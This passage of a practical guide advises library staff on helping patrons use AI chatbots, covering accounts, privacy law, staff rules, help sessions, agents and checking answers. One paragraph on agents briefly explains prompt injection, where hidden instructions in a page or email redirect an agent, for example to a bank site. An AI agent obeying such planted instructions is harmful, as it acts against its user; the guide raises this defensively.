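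Sharing an account also makes the protections for children unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT uses signals such as the topics discussed and the time of day to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Several homework questions after school could therefore switch a library's shared account to the more restricted version for teenagers. If a librarian then proves her age with a selfie or an identity card, OpenAI stops estimating, and teenagers who use the account afterwards get the adult version.

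A person's own account keeps a history, so a jobseeker can come back to his CV next week or continue at home. But it takes time to set up, especially for someone who has never used email. On ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans, OpenAI may train its models on conversations unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" in the settings. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that turning this off does not delete saved conversations, and that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down may still send the whole conversation for training. Anthropic also trains on conversations that users rate, and on those it flags for safety review, even if the user has opted out. A helper should therefore avoid clicking either thumb just to show a client how the buttons work.

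Without a login, people can try a tool immediately and leave no history in an account. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, logged-out users can have one conversation at a time, which disappears when the session ends, though some users may have to log in anyway. Google also offers some features of its chatbot, Gemini, without a login, according to *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps*.

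| | Own account | One shared login | No login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The provider links conversations to the person | Other users can read them | No link to an account, but the provider still receives the text |
| Saved history | Yes, and available at home | Yes, mixed with other people's | Only until the session ends |
| Age limits | The provider can apply them to the individual | The provider cannot tell users apart | They still apply, but the provider knows little about the user |
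| Ease of use | Slow to set up, easy to return to | Quick, but against some providers' terms | Quick, with fewer features |

A session without a login is usually best for a single question on a public computer. Someone who will return to the work needs an account, and the helper should check that the person signs out before leaving. ChatGPT's temporary chats are a useful compromise for people who already have accounts, since OpenAI does not add these chats to their history or train on them.

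An institution can also pay for a managed workspace, where each person has a separate login under the institution's contract. This suits staff and students better than it suits someone who comes in once to ask about a gas bill. By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations in its business and education workspaces. The institution's own rules on access and retention apply, so staff and students should ask who at work or school can read their conversations.

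### What the computer and the provider keep

A conversation with a chatbot on a library computer can leave one copy in the browser and another with the provider, and patrons easily confuse the two. In the published chat from the Public Library Association's January town hall (PLA, 2026), one participant pointed out that using ChatGPT in incognito mode clears the library's computer but perhaps not ChatGPT's own records. OpenAI states in its explanation of incognito mode for its own browser that it keeps signed-out chats for 30 days to detect abuse. It may also keep temporary chats for up to 30 days.

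The library can clear the copy in the browser. Provo City Library in Utah promises in its *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy*, which its board approved in July 2026, that staff will regularly clear data from public AI stations "to the extent feasible and consistent with City technology practices". The library also warns patrons not to submit sensitive personal information and admits that it cannot guarantee other companies' privacy practices. This is honest, but a patron cannot tell from "regularly" whether staff will clear her data before the next person sits down. She could rely on a promise to clear it after every session.

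When people use ChatGPT without an account, OpenAI stores their training opt-out in the browser. Library staff who clear the browser's data may delete the opt-out without realizing it, and the next patron's conversation could then be used for training. Whoever clears the data has to check the setting again afterwards.

American library law may not do much to protect the provider's copy of a chatbot conversation. States typically protect the confidentiality of library records, but a conversation on OpenAI's servers may not count as one. The EveryLibrary Institute, a library policy group, has surveyed the laws state by state, and infoDOCKET's *New Report from EveryLibrary Institute* (2026) describes the survey as covering how these laws "may or may not" protect library users in the age of AI. Until courts or legislatures settle this, staff should not tell patrons that the law keeps a chatbot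 conversation as private as a borrowing record.

### What staff may type in

The American Library Association recommends that libraries prohibit staff from entering certain data into any AI system that the library has not formally approved for that use. The list covers:

- personally identifiable or otherwise sensitive personal information;
- borrowing histories, reading histories and account information;
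- reference interactions, meaning what patrons ask and what staff answer;
- prompts that contain identifiable details;
- staff records and other non-public records.

Surprisingly, this rule covers reference interactions, so a librarian who copies a patron's emailed question into a chatbot breaks it even if she removes the name. In a small town, a question about leaving a violent husband could identify the person who asked it, though the rule may seem excessive for a question about tomato blight. The looser sample wording in ALA's *Library AI Policy* lets staff submit data once they have anonymised it, but this protects patrons only if staff can recognise which details would identify someone.

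Libraries in Onondaga County, New York, have considered a stricter rule. Onondaga County Public Library's draft *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy for Staff* (February 2026) would bar staff from entering a patron's sensitive data into an AI tool, even when the patron asks them to. Staff could still discuss the risks, demonstrate a chatbot with general information, and use vendor tools that the library has approved for personal data.

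Staff have good reasons to refuse even a willing patron. People at a desk tend to agree to whatever the librarian suggests, and many don't know what a provider does with their words. A firm rule also spares staff from having to judge, with a queue waiting, whether someone has understood. A patron who does the typing himself at least sees exactly what he is sharing.

But some people cannot type. Suppose a man who lost the use of his hands after a stroke wants a chatbot to help him answer a letter about his disability benefit. The draft would not let staff stop a man with working hands from typing in his diagnosis. The man who had the stroke cannot make that choice, although he understands the risk just as well.

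Staff could get round much of this by describing his case to the chatbot in general terms, then adding his name and reference number to the finished letter in a word processor, since the chatbot doesn't need either. But a general description may not be enough, because the strength of his case could depend on exactly what he can no longer do. He could dictate to the chatbot himself, but he would be saying his medical history aloud in a public room. The stroke may also have affected his speech, and ALA lists such speech among the things AI tools can fail to understand.

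The rule therefore needs an exception for people who cannot operate the tool. A staff member could explain where the man's words will go, type only what he dictates and the task requires, and use his account or a session without a login, never her own. American disability law supports such an exception, because it generally requires public bodies to make reasonable changes to their rules for disabled people. The draft already allows the county to approve a tool for personal data, but the man would have to wait for the contract.

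### When staff use AI to answer the public

Staff also use chatbots to prepare their own answers, and libraries differ on how much checking they require. In Seattle, an employee who knows the subject must review AI output before the library uses it officially, including in replies to reference questions. The reviewer must record how she checked the output, who decided to use it and why. The *Acceptable AI Use Policy* of Waterloo Public Library in Ontario requires less paperwork, but staff must check reference answers against vetted sources and tell members of the public when they use AI to serve them.

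Seattle's rule offers better protection on difficult subjects, because someone who knows nothing about pensions may not notice a plausible mistake. It is also harder to follow, because if nobody on duty knows about pensions, the librarian has to use ordinary sources instead of the chatbot. That is probably the right result, but it will frustrate staff in small branches. The written reviews also create a privacy risk, because they can preserve what a patron asked and Seattle Public Library is subject to Washington State's public-records law. Staff can reduce that risk by leaving out patrons' names.

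Neither rule clearly covers a patron who reads a chatbot's answer on his own phone and asks the librarian what she thinks of it. She didn't issue the answer, so Seattle's paperwork probably doesn't apply, but he may still rely on her opinion.

### The route without AI

People who can't or won't use AI still need the service. The American Library Association recommends help from a person and, where the library can provide one, an option with little or no automation. A library catalogue, for example, could keep an ordinary search by title or subject beside the AI search box. Where a vendor offers no such option, the association wants the library to document the limitation and identify alternatives.

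The ALA's sample policy adds a legal reason: using AI does not reduce a library's duties under disability law. Some AI tools work badly with screen readers or keyboards, so a blind patron may need the older route more than a patron who dislikes AI. The route also has to work. If a library replaces its enquiry line with a chatbot, listing a phone number that nobody answers is not enough.

### Schools and children

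American schools have to follow privacy law as well as their own policies. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools that receive money from the Department of Education. These schools generally need a parent's written consent before they release a student's education records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026). The right to consent passes to students when they turn 18 or start college. Education records are those that relate directly to a student and are maintained by the school or someone acting for it.

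The word "maintains" matters when a teacher pastes something into a chatbot. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that pupils may mark each other's work, because a grade on a paper is not an education record before the teacher records it in her gradebook. The Court did not decide whether the law protects assignments once pupils hand them in. A teacher who pastes her gradebook into a chatbot is therefore very probably releasing education records, but the law is less certain about essays. Removing the pupil's name is a sensible precaution in either case, though details in an essay, such as a family's divorce, may still identify its author.

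Schools can share pupils' records without consent with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest. The term can cover online services, and Venzke told a House committee that it extends to volunteers. F3 Law's *Legal Considerations for AI in Education* (2026) advises that ordinary educational software typically qualifies, because it does a job for the district and reshares data only for the original purpose. Open generative AI tools may not qualify, because a company that trains a model on pupils' records is using them for its own purposes. The school may then need parents' consent or a contract that forbids such training.

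Parents cannot sue a school for violating FERPA. The Department of Education investigates violations and can ultimately withhold funds. A pupil whose records end up in a chatbot is therefore unlikely to get compensation under the law, which means much of the protection depends on the teacher being careful.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data online from children under 13. K-12 Dive reports that a school district can still consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for education. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed writing this into its rule, but left it out of the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) to avoid conflict with changes the Department of Education was planning. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the commission continues to enforce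 its existing guidance. Since the allowance concerns schools, a public librarian who runs a holiday club should ask the parents for consent.

Providers set their own age limits on top of the law. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18. OpenAI accepts users from 13, with a parent's permission until they are 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version for users OpenAI identifies as 13 to 17. Google generally sets the minimum at 13 for personal and school accounts and 18 for work accounts. Younger children can use Gemini through a Google account that a parent supervises, if the parent turns Gemini on. However, Google's sign-in page says these accounts can't be used with the web version, which a library computer would most likely offer.

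A teacher with a class of 15-year-olds therefore cannot have them open Claude accounts, however good she thinks Claude is. She could probably demonstrate it on her own screen. To prepare lessons, she could use the account OpenAI offers teachers, which is meant only for educational work. OpenAI warns that the school can take control of this account, so she should not use it for private questions. She should also avoid putting her pupils' work in her personal account.

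F3 Law also tells districts to find out whether a tool detects pupils' threats to harm themselves or others, and how it responds. If it sends alerts, the school has to decide who reads them, including at night and on weekends. Buying the feature without deciding this could give parents a false sense of safety.

### How many libraries have written rules

In July, ALA (2026) announced a guide to writing AI policies and called the need urgent. The best figures on how many public libraries have an AI policy come from a spring 2026 survey of public library workers by Library Futures, an American library policy group. *AI Policy for Public Libraries* (Park, 2026) reports that only 9% of the 327 respondents worked at a library with a policy, while 53% worked at one without. A further 21% said their library was writing one, and 17% did not know.

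Most of the 29 respondents who had a policy rated it "not at all useful" for evaluating tools, educating patrons, training staff or thinking about ethics and privacy, but slightly useful for learning what staff may do. Fifteen of them named gaps in their policy. The most common gap was patrons' use of AI, chosen by 12, followed by the process for approving new tools, chosen by ten.

These numbers count people, and several respondents could work for the same library. Workers who care about AI policy were probably more likely to answer, and Park acknowledges that the results cannot be generalized to all public library workers. The result about gaps is especially fragile, since patron use would have tied with the approval process if two answers had changed.

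*Accountability, Integrity*, a study of American and Canadian public libraries, supports this result. It searched more than 200 library websites and found 16 AI policies, a rate of under 8%. All 16 applied to staff and none to patrons. The search could have missed a few policies that libraries keep off their websites, but it did not depend on who chose to answer a survey. Both methods suggest that few libraries have written rules, and that fewer still have rules for the public.

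*A Comparative Analysis of Public Library Generative AI Policies* (Evjy, 2026) compared 16 library systems and found that most aimed at "responsible innovation" but varied widely in how much risk they would accept. Unusually, Provo's policy addresses patrons directly. The Onondaga draft doesn't cover patrons' own use of AI, even though the ban on typing for them affects what they can do.

A useful policy for patrons could fit on one page. It would set out which tools are on the public computers, what information those computers and the tools' providers keep, and whether staff may type for someone who can't. Staff could then answer patrons' questions consistently.

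### Training that AI companies pay for

Rules are of little use to untrained staff, and much of the money for training comes from companies that sell AI. The largest American example is the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, announced in July 2025 with $23 million from three companies. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million in money and technical help, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy set out to give free workshops and online courses to 400,000 teachers within five years, and few school districts could pay for anything similar.

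The companies gain if teachers use AI more, whatever the effect on pupils. Training they fund can serve that interest without containing anything false, for example by spending five hours on planning lessons with a chatbot and ten minutes on when to plan without one. Teachers may also keep using the product they practised on and take it into their classrooms. In American Libraries' *How ALA's AI Guidance Came Together* (2026), McAuley, who co-chaired the group that wrote the library association's guidance, distinguishes "AI evangelism" from AI literacy and says that librarians are not in the business of promoting technology. A course funded by an AI company can turn from literacy into evangelism without anyone intending it.

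Lessons funded by an AI company can still teach students to think critically about AI. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with CodeAI, an education organisation, to teach students and teachers about AI. CodeAI's chief executive said in the announcement that students should be able to catch AI's mistakes and know when to stop trusting it. Whether the lessons achieve this depends on who writes them and whether the funder can object.

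Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but it may not be enough. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers were paid more when the estimates were high. Advisers who disclosed this interest gave more exaggerated advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from training teachers, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that showing a sponsor's logo on the first slide solves the problem.

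Mixed funding helps more, depending on who the funders are. The teachers' academy has less reason to favour one chatbot because three competing companies fund it, although Microsoft supplies more than half the money. But all three companies want teachers to use AI, so adding a fourth AI company would not make the academy any more willing to advise against using it. Money from the union, a foundation or the government would make it more willing, provided that the companies had no power over the content.

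A library that cannot raise such money can still accept a provider's free course on its own terms. It can ask for the slides in advance, have its own staff lead the session, and show a competitor's tool beside the sponsor's. It can also add an hour on tasks that people would do better without a chatbot.

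## Running a help session

Once a library has chosen its tools and rules, a helper can sit down with one person. Suppose the woman whose claim the benefits office turned down brings in the decision letter and asks for help using ChatGPT. Before opening it, the helper should spend five minutes finding out what she needs, then decide with her whether AI suits the task and who will type. If they use it, they remove private details, ask the question, read the answer together and agree what she will do next.

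### Finding out what she needs

Librarians use the reference interview to find out what a patron really needs. The Ohio Library Council's *Module 2*, part of a training course for library staff, describes how the librarian starts with the patron's initial question and asks follow-up questions. A patron who asks where the law books are may want to know whether her landlord can keep her deposit. The woman who asks for ChatGPT probably wants the benefits office to change its decision, and a chatbot is only one way to work on that.

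The draft *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), from RUSA, the American Library Association's division for reference services, describes how to find out what a patron needs. The librarian lets the patron explain the need fully in her own words, then asks open questions like "What additional information can you give me?" Next, the librarian asks narrower questions about what the patron has already found and where she has looked, then rephrases the request and asks whether that is right. The draft treats the patron as the expert on what she wants to know and the librarian as the expert on finding it.

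Before using AI, a helper should also ask what would happen if the answer were wrong. A bad recipe would spoil one dinner, but a wrong appeal deadline could cost the woman months of income, so the helper needs to allow time to check the date.

She may also repeat other people's opinions to the chatbot as fact. If her brother thinks the appeal is hopeless, she might type that it is hopeless and ask how to live on less. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a medical version of this problem, in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, changed its advice when relatives played down a patient's symptoms. The woman can still mention her brother's opinion, as long as she says it is his.

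British community organisations also recommend talking with the person before opening a tool. In research for Good Things Foundation's *Developing AI Literacy With People Who Have Low Or No Digital Skills* (2024), a Manchester organisation described clients who worried that entering their details online would affect their benefits. The woman may have the same fear and not mention it unless the helper asks.

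### Deciding whether and how to use AI

The woman's decision letter may already answer much of her question. These letters normally explain why the office refused the claim, how to challenge the decision and by when. The helper should read the letter with her before either of them asks a chatbot.

The American Library Association's staff guide calls for care in high-stakes matters, and an appeal is one. An appeal also involves drafting, which the guide lists as a potential use of AI, so it helps to split the work. A chatbot can explain a difficult paragraph or turn her notes into a clear letter, but the deadline and the rules should come from the office. If she only needs a phone number, they don't need AI.

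RUSA recommends letting patrons choose whether to watch the librarian search or to search themselves with guidance. Librarians can offer the same choice with a chatbot, within the library's rules on what staff may type. If the woman has no preference, she should probably type, to protect her privacy. How much the helper should type also depends on what she wants to be able to do alone next time.

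Before she types, they should decide what to leave out. The chatbot doesn't need her name, address, bank details or claim number. A photograph of the letter would include all of them, so she should cover them first or copy out only the paragraph she wants explained. She should keep the country, the type of benefit, the date of the decision and the office's reasons, because they all affect the answer.

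### Turning the interview into a prompt

A prompt is the text someone gives a chatbot. A good prompt includes much of what a reference interview brings out, so the helper can write one from the woman's answers.

| The helper asks | The woman adds to the prompt |
|---|---|
| What would you like to happen? | "I want the office to look at its decision again." |
| What does the letter give as the reason? | The country, the benefit, the date and the reason |
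| What have you already tried? | "I rang them on Monday and they told me to write." |
| How much information do you need? | "Keep it to one page, in plain English." |
| Have I missed anything? | "Ask me what you need to know before you answer." |

The last line is there because a chatbot will often answer a vague question immediately, where a librarian would ask for more. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Gemini adapted to ask clarifying questions. People rated the adapted version as more helpful and better tailored to their concerns. The researchers worked for Google, and people's preferences don't show that the answers were more accurate. In an earlier round, the researchers simply told the AI to ask four to ten questions before answering, and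 a helper can suggest the same instruction.

When the answer arrives, the helper can ask the woman to explain it in her own words. If she can't, the answer is too long or too technical, and she can ask for a simpler one. Together they should mark every date, rule and name she will have to check against another source. They should also correct anything in a draft that is untrue or that she wouldn't say. A Sheffield organisation told the Good Things Foundation's researchers that its clients were sending emails with mistakes and "saying things they don't really mean". An organisation in Milton Keynes had seen CVs that still contained the applicant's instructions to ChatGPT.

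The session should end with a specific next step, such as ringing the office before Friday to confirm the deadline. RUSA recommends asking whether the patron is satisfied and offering her a written summary with any referrals. Here the summary could be a slip of paper listing the phone number, the date and the points she still has to check. She should take it home, since the library doesn't need a copy.

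### Where information gets lost

The best evidence on what goes wrong when people use chatbots without a helper comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 British adults, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants played the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that influenced their choice. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

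Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

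Some of the information never reached the chatbot. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the chatbot. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss.

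Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations. That was about 26 points lower than when they were given the full scenario, and the share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower. Most of the loss came after the right condition had appeared on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants listed an average of 1.33, often leaving out the right one.

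The models also made mistakes. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints the message that got the correct advice from GPT-4o. In it, the participant reported the sudden onset of "the worst headache ever", a stiff neck and sensitivity to light.

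A helper could plausibly prevent several of these losses. Before the person types, she can ask what else he has noticed and suggest an open question instead of "Is it stress?". She would probably notice an Australian phone number. Because so much information was lost after the chatbot answered, reading the answer together may help more than improving the prompt. She could have him list every condition the chatbot mentioned, with the most serious first, and take the list to a nurse or doctor.

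The librarian could not have protected the participant who was told to lie down unless she knew the warning signs or checked elsewhere. The advice would have looked sensible, and she would not have seen the other conversation. She also can't judge which of several plausible conditions is the right one. Doctors learn a lot by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an older outpatient study in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one in 66 of 80 cases. But a librarian doesn't know which questions a doctor would ask, so she can only ask general ones.

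Bean and colleagues did not include a helper in their experiment, so these repairs are reasonable guesses. Their participants were also pretending to be patients. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to read carefully, but may also be frightened.

### Newer tests

Much stronger models have replaced the three in that experiment, but several newer tests don't involve human users. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently a patient needed care. They were right 63.6% of the time on exam-style questions and 70.1% of the time on messages written as a patient would write them. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots overreacted to milder cases but recognised psychiatric emergencies when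 the message contained enough detail, which a real user would still have to provide.

Consistency also remained a problem. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, researchers entered each case several times, and in 42% of cases GPT-5 gave both correct and incorrect recommendations. They could raise accuracy by choosing the least urgent answer, but they warned the public against this because it could miss real emergencies. A helper should be equally wary when someone wants to keep asking until he gets the answer he hoped for.

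A study with real patients comes closer to testing a helper. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation the chatbot had with these patients, all at one hospital. They never had to stop a conversation on the study's safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which had no comparison group. More importantly, the observers were doctors, who could recognise a medical mistake.

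*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that finished in July 2025, enrolled 6,360 people to compare a chatbot with web searching. Its design doesn't include a librarian or other helper. A fair test of the helper's role would give everyone the same chatbot and seat a trained helper beside half of them.

### When a relative passes the answer on

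Sometimes the person at the desk is asking on someone else's behalf. *Designing Human-mediated AI Guidance* (Kurashvili, Ivanchenko and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement with a prototype called Ready Together, which helps parents prepare their children for emergencies. A parent describes the child's age, fears and level of understanding, and chooses an emergency, such as a fire or getting lost in a public place. A customised version of ChatGPT then writes explanations, activities and checklists, which the parent adapts for the child.

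The parent therefore has to describe the child to the AI and decide what the child should hear. Six parents tried the prototype and rated it between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5 on questions such as whether the guidance was clear and useful. They thought the AI's text should not go directly to children. Some had trouble with long responses that mixed an explanation, a checklist and an activity, because they had to work out which parts were suitable for the child.

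These ratings are weak evidence of whether the approach works, as Kurashvili and colleagues acknowledge. The six parents who gave them had helped design the system, and no children took part, so nobody measured whether a child understood the advice or could follow it in a fire. The researchers' suggestion to label the parts separately is still useful. A man asking about his mother's new medicine could request one section for himself and another, in larger steps and simpler words, to read to her.

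When a man asks a chatbot about his mother's health, the helper should also ask how he knows the details he gives it. He may have forgotten a symptom, or may think she exaggerates. She can usually speak for herself, so it may be better to ring her from the desk. She can then correct the facts and decide how much to share with the chatbot or the helper.

### Information and advice

The woman with the decision letter asks the helper whether she should appeal. A helper can generally give her information, which means explaining a rule or procedure as they would to anyone who asks. Applying the rule to her circumstances and recommending what she should do is advice, and the helper should leave that to someone qualified to give it.

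For the appeal, he may read the letter with her, explain words such as "reconsideration", find the official form and show her where each answer goes. He can help her put the events in order and use a chatbot to tidy her account of them, provided she confirms it is still true. He may not tell her she will win, choose the grounds for her appeal or decide which evidence matters. He also should not help her leave out work she did while claiming, because that could make a weak appeal fraudulent.

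The line between helping and giving advice stays the same when a chatbot is involved. If the helper types a request for a letter arguing that the office ignored a woman's doctor's report, he has chosen her legal argument for her. She can choose the argument herself, and he can then help with the wording. If the chatbot recommends an appeal and he adds that he would do the same, he has also given advice. He could instead point out that the chatbot may have the rules wrong, and offer to find her an adviser.

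A correct deadline can mislead someone if it applies in a different country or if she also has an earlier one to meet. In the United States, people normally have 60 days to appeal a Social Security decision. In England, for most benefits, someone who is refused must first ask the office to reconsider, usually within a month. A chatbot that doesn't know which country a person lives in could give her the wrong rule. And if the American office were stopping disability payments she already received, she might have only ten days to ask for them to continue during the appeal. A helper who read out only the 60-day rule could cause her to lose those payments while she waited.

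He should therefore refer her to a welfare rights adviser, a legal aid office or, in England, Citizens Advice. If the deadline is close, he can help her ring that day and ask whether she may file a short appeal now and send evidence later. The American Library Association's guide says front-line staff should know when and how to refer people. Keeping the phone numbers on a card at the desk makes this much easier.

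The law enforces this line more strictly in some places than in others. American states allow only licensed people to practise law and differ in how they define it, although Social Security lets people who aren't lawyers represent claimants. In England anyone may advise on benefits, but only regulated advisers may advise on immigration. An English volunteer who recommends a benefits appeal is therefore probably not breaking the law, though he may be breaking his organisation's rules. The better reason for restraint is that he may be wrong. But refusing even to explain the form, as some Florida library managers told their staff to do, is too cautious.

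Medical questions call for similar limits. A helper can assist a man in listing his symptoms and preparing questions for his doctor, or in finding a reliable page about his tablets. She should not tell him which illness he has or whether to stop taking them. If he describes a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck, she should stop the session and call the emergency number.

### When an agent acts for someone

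The woman might prefer an agent to complete the appeal form online. Since an agent could submit a mistake before she has read it, her request for "help with the form" is not enough permission. Before it starts, the helper should make sure she understands and agrees to:

- the websites, files and accounts the agent can open;
- the personal details it will use, and who will receive them;
- the steps it may take without asking her again;
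- how to interrupt it, and which steps she could not undo.

The helper should discuss access to her email with her separately, because her inbox probably contains other people's private messages and password-reset links. For this task, she could download the few documents she needs and give the agent only those. She should also close any other tabs the agent might be able to read.

Only the account holder can give this permission. A daughter who knows her mother's password doesn't automatically have the right to let an agent use it. Benefits offices usually have a formal procedure for appointing a representative, and a helper should direct the daughter to it. The woman's agreement also covers only the task she agreed to, so if the agent finishes the form and offers to update her address on other government sites, the helper should ask her again.

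Both of them should watch the screen while the agent works. They should compare names, dates and amounts with her documents, and check that the web address belongs to the benefits office. A web page or email can contain hidden instructions that an agent may follow as if they came from its user, an attack called prompt injection. If the agent suddenly opens her bank's website during a benefits appeal, she should stop it, because it may be following hidden instructions or may have made a mistake.

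She should also take over when the site asks for a password, a security code or a payment, and when she reaches the declaration at the end of the form, where she confirms that everything is true. If a statement is false, she could have to repay money or face a penalty, and the office is unlikely to accept the excuse that the agent ticked the box. It is safest for the agent to fill in the form and stop, so that she can read every answer and submit the form herself.

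If the patron can no longer explain what the agent is doing, the helper should suggest pausing it, even if it seems to be working well. When they finish, the patron should save the confirmation, remove the agent's access to her accounts and sign out. Otherwise the agent might keep acting for her after she leaves the library.

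## Checking an AI answer before someone relies on it

The woman whose benefit claim the office refused now has a draft appeal letter and, in the same chat window, a page about the deadline and the rules. Both read well, but neither she nor the helper knows yet which parts are true. She wants to post the letter this afternoon, so they don't have time to check everything and have to choose what to check.

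### A procedure that scales with the stakes

The helper can start by breaking the answer into claims, because one sentence often contains several, and any of them could be wrong while the others are right. For example, "You have one month from the date on the letter to send this form to the Leeds office" contains four claims: how long the person has, when that period starts, which form to send and where to send it.

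Next, he and the woman mark the claims her decision depends on, such as the deadline. They can skip any claim that wouldn't harm her if it were wrong, such as the date the government introduced the benefit, which they can probably cut from the letter anyway.

He then checks the marked claims against sources that don't depend on the chatbot. He can check the deadline in the decision letter, on the office's website or by phoning the office. He can check her wages against her payslips, and the dates of her illness against her doctor's letters. A link in the chatbot's answer may lead to a good source, but he has to open the page, read it, and check which country it covers and how old it is.

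The helper writes down what he checked, where and when, on the slip of paper that the person being helped will take home. A note like "Deadline 14 May: page 2 of letter, confirmed by phone 20 April" is enough. It lets a welfare adviser continue from where the helper stopped.

Finally, he tells her what he did not check. If he says only that he has looked at the letter, she will reasonably assume that he vouches for all of it. He can take five seconds to say, "I checked the deadline and the address, but not the part about savings."

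The steps stay the same for every task, but the amount of checking should depend on what an error would do.

| If the answer is wrong | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| She loses little | A recipe or a birthday poem | Only what could hurt someone, such as an allergen |
| She can put it right with some trouble | A complaint to the council | Names, dates, amounts and the address |
| She could lose money or a right | A benefits appeal | Every claim the decision rests on, against an official source |
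| She could suffer serious harm | A change of medicine | Nothing alone: a qualified person has to answer |

If the helper can't find an independent source for a marked claim, the person being helped should leave it out or take it to an adviser. If a queue leaves time for only one check, the helper should confirm the deadline properly and give the person a list of the other marked claims. This will protect the person better than a quick read through the whole letter.

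### What checking does to the risk

Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure at a help desk, but simple arithmetic shows why it should help. Suppose the letter holds 12 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so the letter has about a 46% chance of containing at least one error, even though each claim is very likely to be true.

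Only four of the claims matter to her decision. Before checking, each has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance of at least one error among the four is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If checking catches nine errors in ten, each claim's chance of being wrong falls to 0.5%, and the chance of an error among the four falls to about 2%.

| | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| All 12 claims, none checked | 46% |
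| The four that matter, unchecked | 18.5% |
| The four that matter, checked | 2% |
| All 12 claims, after checking those four | 35% |

The last row shows why he should tell her what he didn't check. Four checks have removed most of the risk she cares about, but the letter as a whole still has about a one in three chance of containing a mistake.

Errors often share a cause. If the chatbot has assumed the wrong country, the deadline, the form and the office may all be wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a mistaken assumption that spoils every claim, and that otherwise each claim has about a 3% chance of being wrong, so that each claim's overall chance of error is still 5%. The chance of at least one error among the four claims that matter is then about 13.5%, lower than if the errors were independent. But once the helper finds that the deadline is wrong, the chance that any other given claim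 is wrong rises from 5% to about 42%. The helper should then stop correcting the letter line by line and look for the assumption behind the mistake.

The risk is higher when the same thing can cause errors in both the answer and the check. Suppose half of the chatbot's errors come from an out-of-date web page, and the helper checks the letter against that same page. He will miss all of those errors and catch nine-tenths of the others, so the chance that at least one of the four claims is still wrong is about 10.5%, not 2%. A phone call to the office would probably catch the errors that come from the page.

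### How often current tools are wrong

The 5% in this example is invented. The closest real measurement is in *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten AI models with web search on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.3% correctly, and the ten averaged about 61%. Five people with a search engine and no time limit averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions.

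Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model got credit only if it chose every correct option and no others. A model that found the correct deadline but added a false condition got no credit. If each option is treated as a separate judgement, the error rate was very roughly 3% for the best model and 6% for the average one, so 5% per claim is a plausible guess for a letter about benefits. Newer models may do better.

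Helpers should worry more about local questions, which people often bring to a library. The models averaged 65.6% on federal questions and 56.7% on municipal ones. They also differed more from each other on municipal questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower on these than on federal questions, while GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher.

Liu and colleagues traced 72.1% of the failures to problems retrieving the right source, rather than gaps in what the models had learned in training. Some models rarely searched, with Gemini 3 Flash doing so for only 13.5% of questions. But DeepSeek V3.2 searched for nearly all of them and still got only 51.1% right, so a chatbot that has searched the web may not have found the right page. A librarian is good at finding the right page, so that is probably the best use of her few minutes. She will probably still make some mistakes, since even the five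 careful people with unlimited time got about 7% wrong.

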